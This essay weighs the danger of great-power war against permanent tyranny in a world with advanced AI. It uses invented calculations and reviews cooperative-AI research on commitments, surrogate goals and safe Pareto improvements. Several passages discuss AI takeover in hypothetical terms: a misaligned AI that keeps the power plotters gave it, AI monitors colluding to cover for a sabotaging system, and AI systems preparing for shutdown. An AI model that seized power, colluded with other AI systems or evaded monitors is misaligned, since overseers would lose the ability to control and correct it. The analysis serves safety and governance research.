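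An AI that held all power would lack even the few restraints on a human dictator. It would not need people to feed or obey it, and it would have no relatives or old comrades to change its mind.

A human coup could lead to an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it to carry out the seizure, and canneasily have other people oversee it. A misaligned system would then have an easy chance to take power for itself. The commenter also reasonably points out that if a plotter did end up in charge, that would be good evidence that the AI was aligned, because it had handed over power it could have kept.

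For someone worried about suffering, it matters a good deal whether a person or an AI takes over. An AI that is indifferent to people has little reason to hurt them on purpose, whereas a human ruler may hate his enemies. Others think the distinction hardly matters. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post that introduces the 80,000 Hours article, reports the complaint that most of the future's value is lost in either case.

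### Murder by governments and death in war

Any case for ranking war above every other danger should compare its toll with that of governments that kill the people under their control. The American political scientist R. J. Rummel spent much of his career making that comparison. He called murder by government "democide", a term that includes genocide, political killings and deaths in labour camps.

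Rummel first estimated that governments murdered 174 million people from 1900 to 1999. In *20th Century Democide* he raised the total to 262 million by adding 38 million deaths in the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1962 and 50 million in European colonies. He estimated that this was about six times the number of people who died in combat in the century's wars.

Scholars have challenged both the definition and the data. Harff, who studies genocide, reviewed Rummel's main book critically in the 1990s, and her later assessment of his work starts by contrasting his broad idea of democide with the narrower one of genocide. Rummel's total also depends heavily on the definition. He first left out the famine under Mao because he thought the government had not intended it, then added its 38 million deaths after a biography convinced him that Mao had known people were starving.

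The figures for particular regimes are also doubtful. Rummel attributed around 43 million deaths to Stalin, while the historian Timothy Snyder, who could draw on Soviet archives, counts six million deliberate killings, or nine million including deaths the regime could have foreseen.

Comparing democide with deaths in combat also makes war look less deadly than it is. The Second World War alone killed more than 60 million people, most of them civilians. Democide and war deaths overlap. Nazi Germany murdered most of its victims during the war and in countries it had invaded, so preventing the war would have saved many of them.

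A ratio of six to one is therefore far too precise, and probably too high. But even low counts put the deaths under three regimes at 32 million. Snyder attributes 11 million civilian and prisoner deaths to Nazi Germany and six million to Stalin, and a low estimate for the Chinese famine is 15 million. Rummel's ratio implies about 44 million combat deaths for the whole century, so these three regimes killed people on the same scale as all its battles.

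None of these regimes was free of rivals, so their record is only limited evidence of what an unrivalled one would do. Mass killing has mostly happened during or soon after wars, revolutions and coups, and a ruler with nothing to fear might have less reason to kill. But rulers can also fear enemies who don't exist. Stalin's police shot around 700,000 people in 1937 and 1938, when the Soviet Union was at peace and its real opponents at home had already lost.

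### A cruel ruler with nobody to stop him

An agent that threatens to cause suffering to win a concession would usually prefer not to carry out the threat. A sadistic ruler wants the suffering itself and would cause it even with no one to bargain with, so better bargaining would not prevent it. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) point out that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits had a part in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. They argue that such people could cause existential risks and s-risks if they had advanced technology, such as AI or software copies of human brains. The Center on Long-Term Risk, whose main concern is conflict between AI systems, hosts their paper on its website.

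Fanaticism could have the same effect as sadism. Many people have believed that heretics or traitors deserve to suffer for ever, and a ruler who could run conscious minds on computers could make that happen. If one star can support 10²⁵ minds, as Sotala and Gloor suppose, a ruler who used a millionth of the star's resources for punishment could torment 10¹⁹ of them, about a hundred million times the number of people who have ever lived. The calculation is only an illustration, but it shows that a ruler could cause an astronomical amount of suffering even if cruelty were not their main purpose.

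It is hard to judge how likely such a ruler is. Most people, including most politicians, are not sadists, but Althaus and Baumann think that malevolent people often rise to power, and a contest for control of the whole world would attract people who want power very badly. Malevolent people may also be hard to spot. *What is malevolence?* describes malevolent traits as lying on a continuum and warns that they are compatible with moral convictions, so a dangerous leader might be sincere and principled about many things.

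Dividing power among more rulers makes it more likely that at least one of them is malevolent. If each of ten rulers independently has a 10% chance of being malevolent, there is a 65% chance that at least one is, compared with 10% for a single ruler. That person would control a tenth of the world's resources instead of all of them, and the other rulers might contain him, but he could also threaten his neighbours. Althaus and Baumann count worse international conflict among the harms that malevolent leaders cause, so keeping such leaders out of power would help whether power is concentrated or divided.

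### Could a single power be safe?

Supporters of a single world order rarely want a dictator. Bostrom's singleton could be a democratic republic, and he suggests that a good one might deliberately preserve different societies within it, so that reformers in one could still learn from another. Rummel's *Death by Government* gives this idea some support. It concludes that democracies commit less democide than other governments, which suggests that how rulers are chosen and restrained matters more than how many there are.

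His revised figures complicate this. He later attributed 50 million deaths to colonial empires. Several of the colonial powers had elected parliaments at home, but the people who died in the colonies could not vote for them. A democracy that dominated the world might likewise treat its own citizens well and everyone else badly, and foreigners would have no other power to turn to. A world constitution would have to protect them too. It would also have to bind the AI systems that enforce it, because the officials who could once have refused an unlawful order might be gone.

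In a world with many powers, states often fail to use the correctives Bostrom describes. The Khmer Rouge ruled for more than three years before Vietnam removed it, largely because the regime had been attacking the Vietnamese border. In Rwanda in 1994, the United Nations cut its peacekeeping force while killers murdered at least half a million people, and perhaps 800,000, in about a hundred days. North Korea has fallen further behind South Korea for half a century, yet its ruling family has kept control and prevented most people from leaving. Rival great powers have also kept tyrants in office as useful allies.

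New weapons could make failures of this kind much worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that ten billion insect-sized armed drones, more than one for every person alive, would fit in one large aircraft hangar. They also think one release of an engineered pathogen could kill most people on Earth unless governments had prepared very thoroughly. In a world of many powers, each would have to refrain from building such weapons and keep them away from terrorists. A single power could inspect every laboratory and factory, but the people it inspected would have no protection if it turned the drones on them.

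## How do the two dangers compare when both are counted?

Nobody can reliably estimate how likely a great war or a permanent tyranny is, or how bad either would be, but a calculation with invented numbers can show what the preference for a dominant power depends on.

### An invented calculation

Suppose a world of several powers has a 10% chance of a catastrophic war that would destroy 100 units of whatever people value. The expected loss is the chance times the damage, or 10 units. Now suppose one power becomes dominant instead, with a 2% chance of setting off the same war on the way. The expected loss from war is then 2 units, so someone who counts only war would judge dominance five times safer.

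But the dominant power might become a tyranny. If the chance of that is 20% and the loss from tyranny would be 60, this adds an expected loss of 12. The total is now 14 for one power against 10 for several, although the risk of war has not changed.

With these costs, dominance is the better choice only if the chance of tyranny is below about 13%. If that chance is 20%, dominance removes 8 percentage points of war risk and adds 20 points of tyranny risk, so it is better only if a war is more than two and a half times as bad as a tyranny. Someone who puts avoiding war above everything else is in effect assuming that war is infinitely worse. Without that assumption, dominance may still be the better choice, but only under some guesses about tyranny.

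The example is biased against dominance in one respect, because it assumes that a world of several powers contains no tyrannies. If ten equal powers each had the same 20% chance of turning tyrannical, and neighbours made no difference, the expected loss from tyranny would again be 12. The total expected loss would then be 22 with several powers and 14 with one dominant power. Several powers would be better only if having neighbours removed more than two-thirds of the harm that tyrannies do, by ending them sooner or making them milder. Neighbours do not reliably do this, as the contrast between Cambodia and North Korea shows.

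### One aligned AI in ten

Tyranny might also come from AI systems that act for themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's Lag-Attack-Defense model predicts whether one such system or several will survive, and they also consider which result would be safer for people. They imagine that each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that it shares humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a safe future, whereas if many AIs survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side.

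Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be better off with the large population of AIs. The aligned tenth would advocate for them, and even if most AIs were hostile, people might have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states sometimes do.

On average, however, aligned AIs hold a tenth of the power in both cases. Having many AIs only makes that share predictable, so the argument depends on whether a tenth is enough to protect people. If it is, people are almost certainly safe with many AIs. If a fifth of the AIs must be aligned to protect them, a large population almost guarantees disaster, and a single AI with a 10% chance of being aligned is the better option.

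Luck matters more when there are fewer AIs. If there are ten, each with an independent 10% chance of being aligned, there is a 26% chance that at least two are aligned and a 7% chance that at least three are. Ten AIs are therefore safer than one AI with the same 10% chance if people need only two aligned AIs to survive, but not if they need three.

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, a tenth of the AIs are aligned, which may well be too few. According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on futures with one or many powerful AIs, other AIs can contain a rogue one if attacking is no easier than defending and a high enough proportion of them are aligned. The essay compares rogue AIs to criminals, who do not destroy a society in which most people cooperate, but in the example nine-tenths of the population would be criminals. Even an aligned majority might not be enough if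 one AI could release a pathogen that the rest could not stop.

Unaligned AIs might protect people as a side effect of competing with each other. Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), suggests that an AI might stop a rival from exterminating humanity because the rival would gain more from the extermination than it would. An AI might also be too busy with its rivals to bother with people. This could give humanity more time, but it gives the AIs no reason to leave people any land or energy once the AIs have settled their disputes.

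The aligned AIs might not keep their tenth of all resources either, because whatever they use to help people can't also go towards growth. If they start with 10% and grow by 5% a year while the rest grow by 6%, they hold about 4% after a century and about 0.1% after five centuries. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention a related worry, an "alignment tax" that makes aligned systems slightly less capable from the start.

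The main advantage of having many AIs is that people can learn from their failures. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* points out that researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, if they had never seen it or anything like it. Developers used trial and error on earlier systems to find methods that worked fairly well. People can try again after building a flawed AI only if it lacks a decisive advantage that would let it rule the world. Its successors can then be better, and the share of aligned AIs may rise above a tenth.

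All this assumes that the AIs succeed or fail independently. If developers train them with the same methods, they may all turn out badly for the same reason. In the extreme case, a population of AIs carries the same risk as a single AI, plus the risk of war. Building them in different ways would help, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that it could make it harder to align them all with one method.

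They also concede that if long wars between AIs were likely enough, a single gamble on one AI might be safer after all.

Their argument can be written as an inequality. Let *a* be the chance that any one AI is aligned, *s* the chance that the aligned minority is enough to protect people, and *w* the chance of a war that destroys them anyway. Having several AIs is safer than having one when (1 − *w*) × *s* is greater than *a*. If *a* is 10% and *s* is 50%, one AI is safer only if the chance of war exceeds 80%. If *a* is 90%, one AI is safer whenever the chance of war is above 10%, even if *s* is 100%.

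The case for several AIs is therefore strongest when nobody knows how to align them reliably, and it weakens as alignment improves. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count an AI as aligned only if it shares the values of humanity as a whole. An AI that reliably obeyed one dictator would not meet that definition. It would be safe for the dictator but might not be safe for anyone else.

### How many people should hold power?

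Even a well-behaved AI has to serve somebody's values. In *The value of moral diversity*, the question is how many people should share power if the aim is a future close to the best possible one. The essay calls these people "powerholders" and supposes that they auction off the resources of space after a rapid advance in AI. They come in three types:

- Bodhisattvas want to fill the universe with flourishing beings of many kinds. The essay treats their values as the correct ones.
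- Rivals also want distant galaxies, but for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or empty space that nobody ever touches.
- Easygoers care about the Milky Way and little beyond it.

Easygoers bid up the price of nearby resources and leave the rest cheap. Bodhisattvas and rivals then split the distant galaxies, which contain nearly all resources. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, all equally rich, the future achieves *B*/(*R* + *B*) of its possible value. With one bodhisattva and three rivals, it achieves a quarter, however many easygoers there are.

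If only a few people hold power, probably none of them is a bodhisattva, and the future is then worth close to nothing on this measure. Each additional person raises the chance of including one. Once the group is large enough to include both bodhisattvas and rivals, adding more people stops helping on average, because the proportion of the two stays the same.

The essay then adds "destroyers", any one of whom can reduce the value to zero, for example by starting a wasteful race to grab resources in space. The table applies the formula to the essay's example, in which one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. The last column adds the assumption that one in 100,000 is a destroyer, which is within the essay's range of guesses.

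| People sharing power | Expected value, no destroyers | Expected value, with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | almost 0 |

Nobody knows how common bodhisattvas are. The essay's rough range is one person in four to one in a million. If the guesses are spread over that range, the benefit of extra powerholders rises slowly until there are about 100,000 or a million of them.

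A second model concerns goods that everyone values a little. Suppose each person gets 1 unit of value from spending on a private project and *m* units whenever anyone spends the same amount on a shared good. If *N* people agree to fund the shared good instead, each gives up 1 unit and receives *m* × *N*. This is worthwhile once *N* is at least 1/*m*, so a good that people value a thousandth as much as their own projects needs a thousand contributors. The essay's guesses for *m* go down to one in a million, so this model also supports having up to about a million powerholders.

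Diversity may also improve people's thinking about values. A lone dictator would probably be surrounded by flatterers, including AI ones, so going from one powerholder to ten or a hundred could bring much of the benefit. Taken together, these models give a best number of powerholders between 10⁴ and 10⁶. Adding destroyers to the bodhisattva model lowers its best number to about 10⁴.

These figures depend heavily on guesses and on assumptions that matter for the comparison between war and tyranny:

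- The models treat powerholders as if they were as different from one another as two randomly chosen people. A clique that seized power would be much more alike, so a hundred plotters might add little more than one.
- They leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the likelihood that ruthless people will win it.
- They assume that twice the resources, well used, are twice as good.
- The destroyer model matters only if one person can do enormous damage before anyone can stop him, which the essay considers rather unlikely.

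The essay gives the first three as reasons for caution and guesses that the best number is higher than its models suggest.

Like nonplus's 23% estimate for rule by fewer than 25 people, the models count people rather than governments, so they are a weaker argument against a single world order than they may seem. A world republic run by a million very different citizens would score well in them. It might also be able to stop destroyers, which would remove the main reason to limit the number of powerholders. The models are clearest as an argument against rule by a small clique. At the rates in the table, 25 people would achieve about 0.25% of the future's possible value.

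### Trade between different values, and threats

These sums assume that people with different values can make deals and keep them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill consider what might prevent that. They think few possible futures come close to the best one. Even two people who both want to maximise happiness may disagree about which experiences are happiest and what kinds of minds should have them, and each might see most of the other's ideal future as a waste.

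Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore put more hope in trade than in agreement. If most people want an ordinary, pleasant utopia and a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Trade works less well between groups that want the same resources for incompatible ends, such as followers of two gods who each want every temple dedicated to their own god.

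Concentrated power can prevent these trades. If only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them has the right values, and everyone else has little to bargain with. MacAskill was surprised by how many people told him that one ruler might be fine, a view he describes in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* They expect a ruler with superintelligent advisers to work out what is good and then do it. If they are right, the loss of 60 assigned to tyranny in the invented example is far too high.

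Moorhouse and MacAskill give several reasons to doubt this. Politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook, and a ruler could do the same with AI. People also don't always do what they know is right. Great wealth doesn't seem to make people much more generous either. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which might earn $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

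A world with many powerholders has its own obstacle, which is that they can threaten each other. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. If he gives in, he loses resources to someone who will use them for things he does not value. Either way, he is worse off than if Alice had never existed. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so over time they could lose most of their resources to people who make them freely.

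Superintelligent systems might draw up contracts that nobody could break, which would make trade possible between people who do not trust each other. But the same technology could also let people bind themselves to carrying out threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure whether the different groups would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or whether it would last. They also say they have not studied threats in depth, and that people avoid publishing on the subject because learning about threats can make them more likely.

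A dominant power could ban extortion and enforce the ban, which might make it look attractive. But if it did so by putting a few people in charge, it would also remove most of the value systems that trade needs. A shared world government might avoid both dangers if minorities had real protection. Under simple majority rule, the majority could ban things that matter much to a minority and little to itself. Moorhouse and MacAskill list this as another way to lose the best futures.

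### How the answer depends on what people value

Threats matter much more on some moral views than on others. Moorhouse and MacAskill first consider views on which a future can be only so good, so more happiness adds little once there is plenty. If good and bad things weigh about the same and are added together, a few carried-out threats make little difference, and a very good future seems likely. If bad things weigh much more, spending a small share of resources on carrying out threats could cancel most of the good.

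On views that place no limit on how good the future can be, the outcome is uncertain even if good and bad weigh the same, because several groups may want as many resources as they can get. If someone could prevent all threats, trade would fall well short of the best future only on these views.

Someone who cares most about people alive today has the best reason to put preventing war first. A nuclear war could kill those people and everyone they know, while the use of distant galaxies hardly concerns them. Such a person still should not ignore tyranny, since they and their children might have to live under it. Those who think everyone has a right to a say in how they are governed would object to a dictatorship even if it kept the peace and treated people well.

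People who care about the very long term have more to lose from a war that ends in extinction, but also more to lose from a bad ruler. Suppose the war in the invented example would kill everyone, so that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving with several powers and a 98% chance with one. Dominance would still be the worse choice if it made the surviving future more than about 8% less valuable on average. An extra one-in-ten chance of a small clique gaining permanent control would be enough, if the future under the clique were worth almost nothing.

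MacAskill's best guess is that, if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve only 5% to 10% of its possible value. On that view, there is far more to gain from improving the future than from ensuring that humanity survives. He says his optimism about trade sets aside s-risks, which he calls "a big caveat!" S-risks matter most to people who give most weight to preventing suffering.

DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes several such views. Some hold that a great deal of happiness could in principle make up for a little extreme suffering, and others that no amount of happiness could. Another, often called the Asymmetry, holds that creating a miserable life is bad, while creating a happy one is at best neutral. Sotala and Gloor contrast these views with classical utilitarianism, which counts happiness and suffering equally and might accept astronomical suffering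 if it were an unavoidable cost of even more happiness.

On a suffering-focused view, ordinary war and tyranny would still be terrible, but the small chance that either led to astronomical suffering would outweigh everything else, including the harms assigned to them in the invented example. Suppose that 1% of wars and 1% of tyrannies would lead to it. With several powers, the risk is 1% of the 10% chance of war, or 0.1%. With one power, it is 1% of the 2% chance of war plus 1% of the 20% chance of tyranny, or 0.22%, so dominance is again worse. If 5% of wars but only 1% of tyrannies led to it, the risk would be 0.5% with several powers and 0.3% with one, so dominance would be better.

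With these chances of war and tyranny, dominance is safer only if a war is more than two and a half times as likely as a tyranny to end in astronomical suffering. So someone who cares most about suffering need not favour one dominant power, even if they believe that conflict between AIs is one of the main causes of suffering.

Either a sadistic ruler or a conflict between AIs could be the more likely cause of suffering. The ruler wants the suffering itself, whereas AIs in a conflict would all be better off avoiding the conflict, as DiGiovanni notes. But few people are sadists, and any AI whose rival cares about suffering might gain from threatening to cause it.

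A single AI could also cause astronomical suffering despite its makers' good intentions. DiGiovanni describes a bug at the AI company OpenAI that caused researchers to train a language model to produce the outputs people rated worst. The stakes were low because people could look at the results and start again. If an AI ruled the world and its makers had designed it to care about suffering, a similar error could lead it to create as much suffering as possible.

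Sotala and Gloor suggest that people who disagree about whether extinction or astronomical suffering is worse should look for measures that reduce one without increasing the other, so that they don't fight over which matters more. People who disagree about whether war or tyranny is worse could do the same. For example, a safeguard that made threats less profitable would reduce the danger of war between several powers without putting any one of them in charge.

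## Do programmes for reducing AI conflict favour centralisation?

Several research programmes already look for safeguards of this kind. They could favour centralisation in three ways. The researchers might want a dominant power. Their proposals might help one to emerge, whatever the researchers want. Finally, their measures of success might give a perfect score to a world under one power because it contains no conflict.

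### What the researchers want

None of the main programmes sets out to create a dominant power. Of these, the Center on Long-Term Risk puts the most weight on conflict. It now divides its work between harmful tendencies in AI systems, such as spite and sadism, and failures of cooperation between systems. Neither subject concerns how many powers there should be. However, the Center's *Research* page describes Clifton's 2020 agenda as still influential, and in that agenda Clifton remarks that a unipolar outcome looks preferable at first sight. This is the closest any of the programmes comes to endorsing centralisation.

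Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), published two years before he helped to launch cooperative AI as a field, lists four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI: lasting totalitarianism, great-power war, AI that does not share human values, and competition so fierce that everyone has to give up what they care about to keep pace. Dafoe did not claim that any one of them overrides the rest.

Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) is mainly about preventing human extinction. They doubt that a situation with one powerful AI and one owner would last long, because outsiders would demand a share of control, the creators might disagree about how to use the system, and customers and rival laboratories would want copies. They call this the multiplicity thesis, and they want researchers to prepare for many people relying on many AI systems before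 that happens. If they are right, dominance would be hard to keep. The thesis is less convincing if the leader uses its head start to disable every rival, as the first AGI does in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model.

Hammond and colleagues list greater decentralisation among the benefits of a world with many AI agents, although they write almost entirely about the risks. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in this area, takes such a world for granted. Its *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) is about how to keep people safe among millions of agents "built and deployed by many different actors".

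These programmes share authors. Clifton co-wrote Hammond's report, as did Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo, who also worked on *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. The programmes' agreement that the future will contain several powers is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had reached it.

The clearest conflict-based case against centralisation comes from outside these programmes, in the forum post *Multipolar AI is Underrated*. The post shares Katzke and Futerman's worry that a bid for dominance could provoke rivals into striking first, and it lists cooperative AI among the building blocks of a safer world with many powers. But it grants that such a world could suffer constant takeover attempts, and argues only that the idea deserves more attention.

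### What the proposals would do

Most of the proposals change how two or more parties deal with each other. The simplest are credible commitments. In Clifton's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater loses nothing and the other loses 3. If A promises to cooperate whatever B does, B gains by cheating. If A can bind itself to cooperate only when B does, B loses 1 by cooperating and 2 by cheating, so it cooperates.

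Dafoe and colleagues give an example of such a conditional promise. Some American states have agreed to award their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have agreed to do the same. Dafoe and colleagues think that software contracts and tamper-resistant hardware could let AI systems make promises like this without a central authority. If they are right, this would weaken the strongest argument for a hegemon, which was that somebody has to enforce agreements.

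Clifton uses the term "peaceful bargaining strategies" for ways of settling a dispute that avoid destructive conflict and that rational parties prefer to fighting. One is his trusted war simulator. Another is collaborative game specification, in which two AI systems build a shared model of their dispute, including how likely each is to carry out its threats, and then use it to work out a settlement. The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes this would stop a system from defying a real threat that it mistook for a bluff. It would not help if the two sides had already committed to incompatible demands.

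Safe Pareto improvements are meant for that harder case. The idea grew out of surrogate goals, which Caspar Oesterheld and Tobias Baumann first developed at the Center on Long-Term Risk. A surrogate goal is something harmless that an agent decides to care about so that other agents will threaten that thing instead of what the agent really values. The Center's example is a button that does nothing.

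Suppose A demands 3 units from B and threatens an attack in which B would lose 10 units and A would lose 2. If B never gives in to threats and A always carries them out, both take those losses. Now suppose B had earlier decided to treat a threat to press a harmless button exactly as it would treat the real threat. A threatens to press the button, B refuses, A presses it, and neither loses anything. If B gave in to threats, it would hand over 3 units in both cases. A therefore gives up nothing by threatening the button, and B is much better off when the threat fails.

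This works only if A can see that B will treat the two threats alike. If B were more willing to ignore the button, A would go back to the real threat. The theory therefore relies on agents that can inspect each other's reasoning or code, but they don't need to agree on what would be fair or who would have won. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* describes the aim as a game with the same strategic structure as the original but better payoffs.

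AI systems might still refuse to use the method. DiGiovanni's recent work for the Center on Long-Term Risk examines three reasons: an agent may expect less damaging clashes to encourage higher demands, it may want to look aggressive, or the parties may disagree about which improvement to adopt. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes a workshop on what AI companies could do to make adoption more likely. Outside experts there urged the organisation to test models for clearly bad behaviour.

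All these methods require several actors. A power with no rivals has nobody to exchange promises with, and it does not need to threaten people when it can take what they have. In this sense the research is most useful in a world that has not centralised.

The methods do not guarantee that several actors will survive, though, even if they prevent all violence. Suppose two equal powers own 50 provinces each and settle every dispute over a province with a fair draw from a war simulator. One of them will eventually own all 100 provinces. On average this takes 2,500 draws, and fewer if winning provinces improves a power's odds in the next draw.

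### One system with many owners

Critch and Krueger also make a proposal that would reduce the number of rival AI systems. They argue that companies and governments race partly because only the winner will decide how the technology is first used. If several parties could steer one system together, for example because it took account of each party's beliefs and values, they would have less reason to race.

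A joint AI system centralises the technology while spreading control over it. If it became powerful enough, its owners would become a singleton by consent. Critch and Krueger suggest giving every member of a diverse governing committee the authority to begin shutting the system down. They also want the committee to be able to discuss a shutdown in private, so that the AI cannot prepare for it.

Critch and Krueger's proposal for "existential safety systems" needs similar protection. These organisations, made up of people, software or both, might monitor factories around the world, warn of coming wars and order dangerous machines to shut down. Of all the proposals, this one comes closest to a world authority. Critch and Krueger accept that anyone who controlled such a body could misuse it. They expect governments to insist on wide international representation, and warn that the system might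 never be built if governments cannot agree on it.

### Making a world of many powers safer

Research that helps rivals avoid war weakens the case for a single dominant power. In the hypothetical calculation that weighed war against tyranny, a world with several powers had a 10% chance of catastrophic war, and dominance by one power was better only if the chance of tyranny was below about 13%. If better bargaining cut the chance of war to 5%, the chance of tyranny would have to be below 5% for dominance to be better.

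The same tools might also make the rise of a dominant power less violent. If they halved the chance of war during that rise as well, from 2% to 1%, the threshold would be about 7%. Dominance would still look worse than it did before the research. The only exception is research that mainly helped a rising power take over peacefully.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives two more reasons to think that cooperation works against domination. AI systems that cooperate well could act together to restrain one that seeks power, and societies that cooperate well can more easily replace bad institutions they have come to depend on. Both reasons depend on the cooperators wanting to limit power.

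The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that learning the limits of cooperation could show how likely several powers are to coexist indefinitely and how much they would lose through failed bargaining. If researchers found that even very capable, mutually transparent AI systems could not avoid ruinous wars, that would strengthen the case for a single power. Other results could weaken it, so a programme is not biased towards centralisation simply because it studies conflict.

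### Peace by surrender

The measures are less neutral than the aims, because a world with a single ruler would score perfectly on any count of conflicts. Hammond and colleagues' shared-lake example shows how this can affect experiments. Its main result was how often the resource survived, and it would have survived every time if one agent had driven the others away and fished sparingly by itself.

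The Center on Long-Term Risk favours a different measure, the cross-play score, which is roughly the average result when agents from separate training runs meet. It is a good test of whether systems from different developers can work together. In the game of Bach or Stravinsky, for example, two people want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. Agents trained with a method called LOLA cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but in this game, agents from separate runs often ended up at different concerts.

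Domination can still go unnoticed in an average. Suppose each person gets a payoff of 3 from attending the concert they prefer together, 2 from attending the other one together, and nothing from going alone. A pair that takes turns averages 2.5 each. If one person always gives in, the pair's average is also 2.5, because one gets 3 and the other 2.

Safe Pareto improvements protect weak parties better, because by definition they leave nobody worse off than under the original strategies. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers it an advantage that they work "without shifting bargaining power". But if A would have destroyed B, an arrangement that leaves B barely surviving still counts as an improvement. Because the method takes the existing balance of power as given, it suits a world of rough equals much better than one with a hegemon.

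Other measures reward aggression. In a contest that ranks agents against one another, hurting a rival helps an agent's rank as much as doing well. The Cooperative AI Foundation published a post in July 2026 on running competitions without such spiteful incentives. The Center on Long-Term Risk has studied whether training a model on zero-sum games makes it spiteful in general.

### Cooperation against outsiders

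Cooperation between some parties can hurt the rest. Dafoe and colleagues mention criminals who use cryptocurrencies and online reputation systems to trust one another, and add that greater unity within one country can be dangerous for its rivals.

Binding promises between AI systems could produce a dominant power without any single country pulling ahead. Suppose five powers each hold 20% of the world's resources, and the AI systems of three of them can make binding promises to one another. Those three can act as one power with 60%. The other two may not trust each other enough to resist together. On a measure that counted only the welfare of the cooperating parties, this outcome would be a success.

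The skills that allow cooperation also help with coercion. An AI that understands what its partner wants also knows what its partner fears, and the ability to commit to promises also makes it possible to commit to threats. Dafoe and colleagues hypothesise that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill usually do more good than harm. They argue that shared gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train hard remain evenly matched, while gains in cooperative skill add up.

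They acknowledge that this argument is strongest when coercion only moves wealth from one party to another. For destructive weapons they rely on deterrence, and point out that nuclear weapons have not made the world more violent. This is true so far, but a single failure of deterrence could change that. The hypothesis also depends on the gains being widely shared, which an AI race might prevent.

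Their third argument for the hypothesis is historical. Single cells joined to form animals, and tribes gave way to cities, states and then a global economy, so larger cooperative groups seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones. Of all the arguments in these programmes, this one comes closest to favouring centralisation. But many large states grew by conquest, so their success doesn't show that people joined them willingly. Dafoe and colleagues also think competition between groups probably drove all these changes. If so, a single worldwide group with no rivals would lose the pressure that led its members to cooperate.

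They suggest looking for skills that help cooperation more than coercion. A contract that both parties must sign may be safer than a commitment that one party can make alone, because few people would agree to be threatened. The Cooperative AI Foundation has since funded Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, to develop ways to measure AI systems' coercive abilities.

### When cooperation removes a check

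Some arrangements are safe only because the parties do not cooperate. Hammond and colleagues report that after German petrol stations began using pricing algorithms in 2017, profit margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations. The algorithms did not need a secret agreement to avoid competing on price, and drivers paid more as a result.

AI safety depends on similar rivalry, because many plans for controlling advanced systems use one model to check another. Suppose three AI monitors each catch 90% of a fourth system's attempts at sabotage. If they make mistakes independently, one attempt in a thousand gets past all three, but if they cover for the fourth system, every attempt succeeds. Training all four to cooperate with one another without limit would therefore make them less safe.

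The same could happen between countries. An earlier argument for having many AI systems was that if one went rogue, the others could contain it. If the systems of four rival powers came to rely on one another more than on their owners, the owners would lose that protection without a war. Critch and Krueger warn that research on cooperation between machines could produce a runaway economy in which AI systems deal so well with one another that they no longer involve people. They want researchers to plan for human participation from the start.

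Close enough cooperation becomes a merger. An animal's cells have separate lives, but they cooperate so closely that nobody considers them rivals. Critch and Krueger do not settle when a group of AI systems should count as a single system, and think both descriptions may sometimes be useful. Hammond and colleagues warn that groups of agents could develop goals and abilities that no member has. Such a group could become what Bostrom calls a singleton, even if each agent started out working for a different government.

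A merger need not be a disaster for people. Two countries might combine their AI systems as companies form a joint venture, with each able to withdraw. The merger becomes dangerous when neither can withdraw because the combined system no longer depends on them. The Hammond report counts collusion as a failure, so it does not treat all cooperation as good. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* describes support for one student who will study how agents coordinate covertly and another who will use decoy agents to detect collusion.

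The Center on Long-Term Risk's published worries about its own work are different. In its 2025 review, it mentions that attempts to promote safe Pareto improvements might undermine them, and says it is studying how its interventions could backfire. Someone whose main concern is astronomical suffering has good reason to start with these worries, but the possibility that an AI could bargain peacefully and still take everything belongs among them too.

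### A more neutral score

A fairer measure would separately record how much value the parties destroy, what each keeps, and whether each can still refuse the next demand. The table applies this measure to the earlier example, in which A and B dispute a prize worth 1, A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and war destroys 0.1 of value for each side.

| Outcome | Value destroyed | What B keeps | Can B refuse the next demand? |
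|---|---|---|---|
| A and B agree on a 60–40 split | 0 | 0.4 | Yes |
| A and B fight | 0.2 | 0.3 on average | Only if it wins |
| B surrenders everything | 0 | 0 | No |
| A rules alone and gives B a share | 0 | 0.4 | No |
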